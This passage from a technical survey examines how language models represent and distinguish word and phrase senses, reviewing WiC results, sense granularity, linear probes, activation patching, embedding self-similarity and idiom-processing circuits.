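Ordinary mistakes in choosing senses do bias answers towards "different" when a word has three or more senses, because two wrong choices rarely match. At the models' accuracy on single sentences, the formula predicts about 86% accuracy on same-sense pairs and 92% on different-sense pairs. Even with the list and written reasoning, the measured gap between the two kinds of pair was almost four times the predicted gap.

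Some models also prefer negative answers whatever the question. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same factual questions to four models in two formats. In one, the models answered "yes" or "no", and in the other they chose between two statements, one equivalent to each answer. The preference for negative answers was weaker when the models chose between statements, so much of it was for the word "no" rather than its meaning. It was strongest when a model lacked the knowledge to answer.

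Zhou and colleagues always asked whether the meaning was the same, so the answer for different meanings was always "False". A preference for negative words could account for some of the errors. The effect of written reasoning doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Song and colleagues found that written reasoning tends to strengthen the preference for "no", but in the WiC results it narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair from 38 points to 27 when there was no list. Asking whether the meanings are different would separate the two explanations, because "True" would then be the answer for different senses.

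Comparing only the topics of the two sentences would also produce too many "different" answers. Zhou and colleagues didn't hide or replace the word, so their results can't show how much this matters.

The direction of error is therefore good evidence against the explanation that the models ignore context and use a default meaning, but it is consistent with several others. Zhou and colleagues favour the view that the models understand both uses and distinguish meanings more finely than the dataset does.

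### Where one meaning ends and another begins

Sense granularity is how finely someone divides a word's meanings into separate senses. The researchers illustrate it with two sentences, one about a woman who joined a tennis club and one about a club that voted to raise its membership fees. The official answer is "same", because both clubs are organisations that people join. A model might answer "different" because one is a place for sport and the other is a body that makes decisions. That model has understood both sentences, and a dictionary with finer senses could even list the two uses separately. But a test whose only other senses of "club" are a nightspot and a heavy stick will mark the answer wrong.

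To find out how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues had annotators review 260 of the models' errors, all from prompts with written reasoning. The annotators first judged each pair themselves, then read the model's reply and classified the error.

| Annotators' verdict | Coarse test | Fine test |
|---|---|---|
| The model was right | 39 | 76 |
| It misread the word in at least one sentence | 54 | 19 |
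| It read both correctly but answered wrongly | 21 | 33 |
| Other, missing or undecided | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 140 |

On the fine test, the annotators agreed with the model on more than half of the answers that had been marked wrong. If that share held for all errors on this test, the average accuracy with written reasoning would rise from about 69% to about 86%. The higher figure is probably too high, because nobody reviewed the answers marked correct, and some of those must be wrong by the annotators' standard. Most of the pairs also had only one annotator, who might have found a fluent explanation persuasive.

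The coarse test gives less support to the idea that the models mainly draw finer distinctions between meanings. The most common error there was misreading the word (54 of 120). One example is "club," the hardest noun for both 70-billion-parameter models. They scored 73% and 76% on its pairs even with the list and written reasoning. They chose its sense correctly in only 82% to 83% of single sentences, which gives an expected score of 76% to 77% on pairs under the formula. So once the models had the list, most of their trouble with "club" came from deciding what the word meant in each sentence.

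When a model distinguished meanings differently, its distinction was usually too fine. On the coarse test, the annotators noted an overly fine distinction in 32 cases and an overly coarse one in none. On the fine test, the counts were 31 and 14. These counts are rough because the annotators were supposed to answer this question only when a model had read both uses correctly but answered wrongly, and there are more notes than such cases.

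People also have trouble telling close senses apart, and the lexicographers who relabelled the WSD test set sometimes disagreed. The coarse scores are therefore a better guide to whether a model uses context, since few readers would confuse a river bank with a financial one.

The argument that WiC and WSD are equivalent assumes that two uses of a word have the same meaning exactly when they have the same sense. Hauer and Kondrak call this the sense-meaning hypothesis. They take the senses from WordNet and assume that everyone who judges whether two uses have the same meaning applies the same standard, with or without a list of senses.

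Hauer and Kondrak checked this on 60 random pairs from MCL-WiC, whose annotators had labelled pairs "same" or "different" without following WordNet. Choosing a WordNet sense for each use gave the official label in 55 cases. They attributed the other five to errors and omissions in the resources. In one of the five, the official label gives "campaign" the same meaning in "during the election campaign" and in a sentence about a campaign that had a positive impact on behaviour. They call this label a mistake because the Oxford English Dictionary separates the two meanings.

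But many readers would accept that label. If a "same" label is wrong whenever any dictionary separates the two uses, hardly any such label could count against the hypothesis. The 55 agreements are better evidence that careful annotators often divide meanings the same way WordNet does. However, the annotators had dictionaries and written guidelines, which a model given only two sentences and a question lacks.

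The assumption of a shared standard fails in practice. When given a list of senses, the models in Zhou and colleagues' study did roughly as well on pairs as the equivalence predicts, except for Mistral 7B. Without the list, each model had to use its own standard, and the average score on the coarse test fell by six or seven points.

Another solution is to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale of several steps. In the CoMeDi shared task, which *Funzac at CoMeDi Shared Task* (2025) describes, annotators used such a scale to rate how closely two uses of a word are related, and systems had to model where the annotators disagreed. The tennis club and the club that votes on its fees could then be rated as close but not identical, and a model would not have to guess how different two uses must be for the dataset to count them as different meanings.

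## How context changes a phrase's representation inside the model

A model can give the wrong meaning of "massive figure" either because its vectors contain no information about which meaning fits the passage, or because they contain that information but the model doesn't use it to answer. Researchers can't distinguish these failures from the answer alone, so they also examine the vectors. They use a linear probe to test whether the information is present and causal tracing to test whether the model uses it.

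### Linear probes and causal tracing

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for "massive figure", they would run many passages through the model, save the phrase's vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer, and label each vector with the right sense. The probe then learns a weight for every number in the vector, so that

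$$P(\text{number sense}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

is high for the number sense and low for the statue sense. Its accuracy on new passages is the result.

High probe accuracy means the vectors contain something that correlates with the sense, which could be as simple as the topic of the passage. The probe may also have memorised its training examples. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, therefore repeated their tests with random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and with each word taken out of its sentence. If a probe does equally well without the sentence, it isn't relying on context.

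Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe learns its own weights, and the model's later layers may respond to quite different features of the same vector. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) contrasts probing with causal tracing on exactly this point. Causal tracing, also called activation patching, changes a vector and measures what happens to the answer:

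1. Run the model on a "clean" input, such as the passage about Samson, and save the vectors of "massive figure" at one layer.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" input, such as the passage about Honda, and record its scores for "huge model" and "giant number".
3. Run it on the Honda passage again, but replace the phrase's vectors at that layer with the saved ones and let the remaining layers continue.
4. Measure how far the scores have moved towards "huge model".

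If $D$ is the model's score for "huge model" minus its score for "giant number", the usual summary is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. In a related method, a knockout, researchers replace part of the model's processing with zeros or an average and check which answers get worse.

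Heimersheim and Nanda, cited in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), treat a patching result as evidence that a vector contributes in one set-up, not as a full explanation. The result also depends on which corrupted input researchers choose and how they measure the answer (*Weight Patching*, 2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) overstates this evidence when it describes patching as a route to "rigorous causal proof".

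### How much a vector changes with its context

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector varies between sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The words each occurred in at least five contexts. "Dog", for example, appears in one sentence about a panda dog running on a road and in another about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. If $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the word's vector in its $j$th sentence, its self-similarity at a given layer is the average over all pairs of its $n$ sentences:

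$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{v}_k)$$

A self-similarity of 1 means that context doesn't change the vector's direction. But lower values are hard to interpret on their own, because the vectors of all words tend to point in similar directions. In GPT-2's last layer, two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity of almost 1. A self-similarity of 0.95 would indicate little influence from context if random words averaged 0, but a great deal if they averaged 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words at each layer.

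With this correction, self-similarity was lower in the higher layers of all three models, so context changed the vectors more there. But much of this change was unrelated to word senses. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the most variable vectors, probably because they occur in so many contexts.

Ethayarajh also reports that, after a similar correction, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors. This figure is doubtful. By the paper's formula, if a word's vectors have roughly the same length, the share before correction can't be lower than their average cosine similarity. Even the vectors of random words have an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, yet the paper reports a share before correction of only about 30%.

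Yu and Ettinger used 410 reversed pairs, such as "law school" and "school law". These pairs are a hard test of averaged vectors because both phrases contain the same two words, so their averages can differ only to the extent that the model's layers have changed each word's vector. Even with sentence context, the correlation with human ratings stayed below 0.3 for every model.

The researchers also trained a small classifier to tell paraphrases from other phrases, because cosine similarity might have missed the relevant information. The classifier did very well on ordinary pairs. They then used only pairs that share exactly half their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" was paired with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. Accuracy dropped to just above 50% for phrases alone, and the best result with sentence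 context was about 60%.

The models did better on a test of whether "horse ran" is closer to "gallop" and "color ran" is closer to "dissolve". But the test had only 16 comparisons, and a model could pass by linking "horse" with "gallop" without working out what "ran" means.

These results are compatible with Ethayarajh's, because a word's vector can change considerably between sentences and still mostly reflect which word it is. Ethayarajh found that vectors of the same word resemble each other more than vectors of different words. Yu and Ettinger swapped one phrase of a pair for the other and kept the rest of the sentence the same, so they didn't test whether the vector of "massive figure" changes when the context calls for its other sense.

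### Which layers separate the senses

Examples with sense labels test this more directly. For each layer of BERT, Loureiro and colleagues averaged the vectors for each sense over its examples in SemCor, then assigned each new use of a word to the sense with the closest average. They tested this on 14,645 labelled words from another corpus, MASC. The lower layers separated the senses less well than the upper ones, which supports the common practice of adding up the last four layers, although that wasn't the best choice.

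Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, used a similar method on more encoder models, all with twelve layers. They took examples from SemCor and the Oxford Dictionary of English, computed the averages from 80% of them and tested on the rest. They left out words with only one sense and senses with fewer than five examples. The scores are F1, with the best layer's number in brackets.

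| Model | SemCor, first layer | SemCor, best layer | SemCor, last layer | Oxford, best layer | Oxford, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.75 | 69.70 (10) | 68.09 | 88.10 (11) | 87.54 |
| RoBERTa | 49.11 | 69.70 (10) | 65.59 | 87.66 (11) | 86.51 |
| ELECTRA | 48.22 | 70.20 (9) | 66.98 | 86.57 (5) | 82.20 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.03 | 71.05 (7 and 8) | 55.15 | 90.46 (7) | 75.94 |

On SemCor, the best layer scored 21 to 28 points higher than the first on the same items. The layers in between must have added information from the context that helps separate the senses, even though the model wasn't trained on the task.

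DeBERTa-v3 lost about 16 points between its best layer and its last, so a test that uses only the last layer could badly underestimate it. BERT lost less than two points, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain why its contextual embeddings did so badly after retrieval training in the tests by Pham and colleagues. Teglia and colleagues also cut DeBERTa-v3 down to its first seven layers and trained it to choose senses. It scored 79.5, the same as the full model.

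Scores were about 20 points higher on the Oxford examples than on SemCor, although words average almost the same number of senses in both (2.93 and 2.82). Most of the gap remained with exactly five examples per sense. Teglia and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the examples. At layer 8 of DeBERTa-v3, examples of different senses had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the Oxford data and 0.46 in SemCor. Dictionary examples illustrate each sense clearly, while SemCor consists of ordinary text from the 1960s.

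A score near 90 therefore partly reflects how easy the contexts are to tell apart, and matching their topics may often be enough to answer correctly. The SemCor scores are also hard to judge, because the researchers don't report a score for always choosing the most frequent sense on the same items.

### Probes that do better than the model's answers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?*, compared probes with prompted answers on Word-in-Context (WiC). For each item, the probe received the target word's vectors from the two sentences, $\mathbf{h}_1$ and $\mathbf{h}_2$, and the size of the difference between them at every position:

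$$[\mathbf{h}_1;\ \mathbf{h}_2;\ |\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_2|]$$

For the prompted answers, they asked the model whether the word means the same in both sentences and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They tried several wordings of the question and kept the best result.

| Model | Prompted answer, % correct | Probe, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50 | 65 |
| BERT-large | 53 | 65 |
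| GPT-2 | 49 | 58 |
| T5-small | 49 | 61 |
| T5-large | 50 | 65 |
| Flan-T5-large | 59 | 68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' vectors contain knowledge of word meaning that the models don't use in their answers. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled WiC items and could learn how the dataset separates "same" from "different". Most of the models had no such training and weren't built to follow instructions. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained on many tasks with instructions, including WiC, had a gap of 9 points, compared with 15 for the original T5.

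The probe may not have detected the word's sense either. BERT scores about 65% on WiC with the target word hidden, so a probe could reach the same score by comparing the other words in the two sentences. GPT-2's 58% is no better than the 58.7% that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados got by averaging Word2vec vectors over whole sentences.

GPT-2 also has the disadvantage of reading only from left to right. Feng and colleagues tested two Llama models after extra training to read in both directions. On WiC, this change alone made the smaller model worse and the larger one better. Both improved with contrastive training, which moves the vectors of similar texts together and those of different texts apart. The smaller model's cosine similarities were then more useful for judging WiC items than those of either size of BERT. A low probe score for a left-to-right model can therefore mean that the model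 hadn't yet read the words that determine the phrase's meaning.

In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report a wider gap between probes and answers, but they asked models a different question, whether a sentence is ambiguous. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" is ambiguous because either of them could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "book" leaves only one sensible reading. They tested four models of about seven billion parameters with eight prompts. On sentences of this type, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to about 53%. Gemma scored highest, but it answered "yes" almost every time.

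Probes did much better on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. From layer 5 onwards, the vectors of the last noun and the final punctuation mark gave an accuracy of 90% or more. But the right answer for these variants depends largely on whether the last noun is something people look through, so a probe could learn to recognise words like "telescope" and "binoculars". The result therefore doesn't show a general ability to detect ambiguity. The set probably contains other clues too, since the vectors of the first noun and the verb gave 60% to 70% accuracy before the models had processed the last noun.

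At the end of the prompt, where the models start to write their answers, probes reached 85% to 90% from layer 12 onwards. Information about the right answer was present there, but the models' answers were still often wrong. Karamolegkou and colleagues didn't change the vectors at this position, so their probes can't show whether the models used any of that information.

### How a model retrieves the meaning of an idiom

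Oh, Huang and colleagues intervened in the model's processing in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*. They took 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible and put each one in a sentence that stops before showing which meaning is intended, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuing with "old" or "sick" would suggest dying, while "angry" or "mad" would suggest a real kick.

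They needed a list of such words for every idiom. A larger Llama model wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"), and they compared its scores for the next word after each. The 20 words that gained most from the figurative paraphrase became the figurative list $C_f$, and the 20 that gained most from the literal one became the literal list $C_\ell$. For a sentence $s$, the strength of each reading is the total probability of its words:

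$$F(s)=\sum_{c\in C_f}p(c\mid s)\qquad\qquad L(s)=\sum_{c\in C_\ell}p(c\mid s)$$

Most of the experiments use Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's vector separately. Oh and colleagues knocked out one part at a time at the idiom's words, replacing its output with an average over all the idiom sentences. In layers 0 to 3, this weakened the figurative reading and strengthened the literal one. For example, knocking out attention in layer 1 lowered $F$ by 0.30 and raised $L$ by 0.16. From layer 4 onwards, knockouts at these words had almost no effect. The early layers therefore seem to retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. Tests on three other models, with up to eight billion parameters, gave similar results.

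Attention consists of many heads, each of which can move different information. The researchers removed heads one at a time and found the 20 that most supported the figurative reading at the expense of the literal one. Of these, 18 are in the first four layers. They then copied the output of these heads and of the early feed-forward parts from the idiom sentence into the model's run on its literal paraphrase. On average, $F$ rose by 0.17 and $L$ fell by 0.29, while copying random components changed each by less than 0.01. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, at 0.49 and 0.58, so the effect must have been small or reversed for some idioms.

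The model retains the idiom's literal meaning. Patching revealed two routes from the idiom to the prediction, one of which runs through the next word, "because". After layer 4, the vector for "because" is closer to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. Replacing this vector with the one from the figurative paraphrase raised $F$ by up to 0.17. Using the vector from the literal paraphrase instead raised $L$ by up to 0.13 and lowered $F$ by up to 0.10.

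The other route goes directly from the idiom's words to the end of the sentence. Replacing the vectors of the idiom's words while restoring the original processing at "because" isolates this route. Removing the literal meaning from it lowered $L$ by up to 0.25 and raised $F$ by up to 0.20. Removing the figurative meaning changed each by at most 0.10. The direct route thus carries mostly the literal meaning, and both readings are still available when the model predicts the next word.

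### When context starts to act

Oh and colleagues then added a sentence before the idiom. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests dying, and "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests an actual kick. Knocking out the early feed-forward parts lowered $F$ by up to 0.62 after a figurative sentence and up to 0.33 after a literal one. The model still retrieved the figurative meaning in a literal context, but apparently less strongly. Part of the difference may be because $F$ starts lower in a literal context and has less room to fall. For the early attention parts, the drops were almost the same in the two contexts, at 0.33 and 0.32.

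In layers 3 to 7, the effect of attention depended on the context. After a literal sentence, knocking out attention strengthened the figurative reading and weakened the literal one, so attention in these layers normally pushes the model towards the literal meaning.

Another experiment tested whether this help comes from the context sentence. In attention, the model compares each word's query with the keys of the available words to decide how much of each word's value to take in. The researchers kept the idiom's queries but swapped in keys and values from a run with the opposite context. This moved the model's reading of the idiom towards the opposite context. The swap had an effect as early as layer 0 when the original context was figurative, but mainly in layers 2 to 6 when the original context was literal.

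In these experiments, context already influenced the reading while the model was retrieving the figurative meaning, and the literal meaning had its own route. This differs from a default that context has to override, where the model would first settle on the figurative meaning and then cancel it. A model could therefore wrongly choose the figurative meaning because context didn't weaken retrieval of that meaning enough, the correction in the middle layers failed, or the figurative route outweighed the literal one at the end. Tests that only score answers, such as DICE, can't show which of these caused an error.

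The order of the text probably matters too, and here the context always came first. If the words that settle an idiom's meaning come after it, a left-to-right model has already computed the idiom's vectors and can't revise them. It would have to recover the literal meaning at a later word, perhaps from information the direct route preserved.

These findings describe successful cases, because the researchers kept only the items in which context moved the predictions the right way. Much larger models' failures on idioms used literally could have other causes. The researchers also warn that knockouts and swaps can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use, which makes explanations based on these interventions less certain.

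### Swapping the vectors of ambiguous words

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) applied similar methods to single words in GPT-2, a three-billion-parameter Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Some of the words, such as "bear", have unrelated meanings, while others, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, have related ones. At every layer, they compared the word's vectors in two sentences. They also used the logit lens, which converts each vector directly into a prediction of the next word.

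In all three models, the two vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the predictions differed most in the final layers. Two late vectors can therefore be similar and still lead to very different continuations, so cosine similarity between last-layer embeddings, which many of the tests on phrases rely on, may miss differences that affect what the model does next. Scott and colleagues cite a similar 2024 finding by Capone and others. Some generative models rated the similarity of word uses moderately like people did, but those ratings correlated only weakly with the similarity of the models' own embeddings. The models' answers were more informative than their vectors in that case, whereas the reverse was true with WiC.

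Scott and colleagues also swapped the word's vectors between the two sentences, and swaps in late layers strongly changed the predictions. They take this as causal evidence that the late vectors determine the output. But if the prediction comes from the same position as the swapped vector, hardly any processing remains after the last layer, so a swap there must transfer the prediction almost completely, whether or not the vector contains the word's sense.

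Some of the sentences are also unsuitable for left-to-right models, such as the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". Both sentences are identical through "bank", so the model computes the same vector for that word in each, and swapping the vectors can't change anything. "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear" are a better pair because the words that settle the meaning come before "bear", although "bear" is a noun in one and a verb in the other. A cleaner experiment would use only pairs where the words that settle the meaning come first and the ambiguous word is the same part of speech in both. It would also measure how earlier layers affect a later answer about the meaning.

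The patching experiment in *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) is closer to phrase sense disambiguation (PSD), because the same word appears twice in different contexts. Inserting the word's vector from one context made that context's continuation more likely in a wide range of models. The vectors evidently encode which context each occurrence belongs to, and the models use that information. But "France" means the same country both times. Swapping the vectors of the two occurrences of "massive figure" in a PSD document would test whether a model also uses them to determine whether the phrase means a number or a statue.
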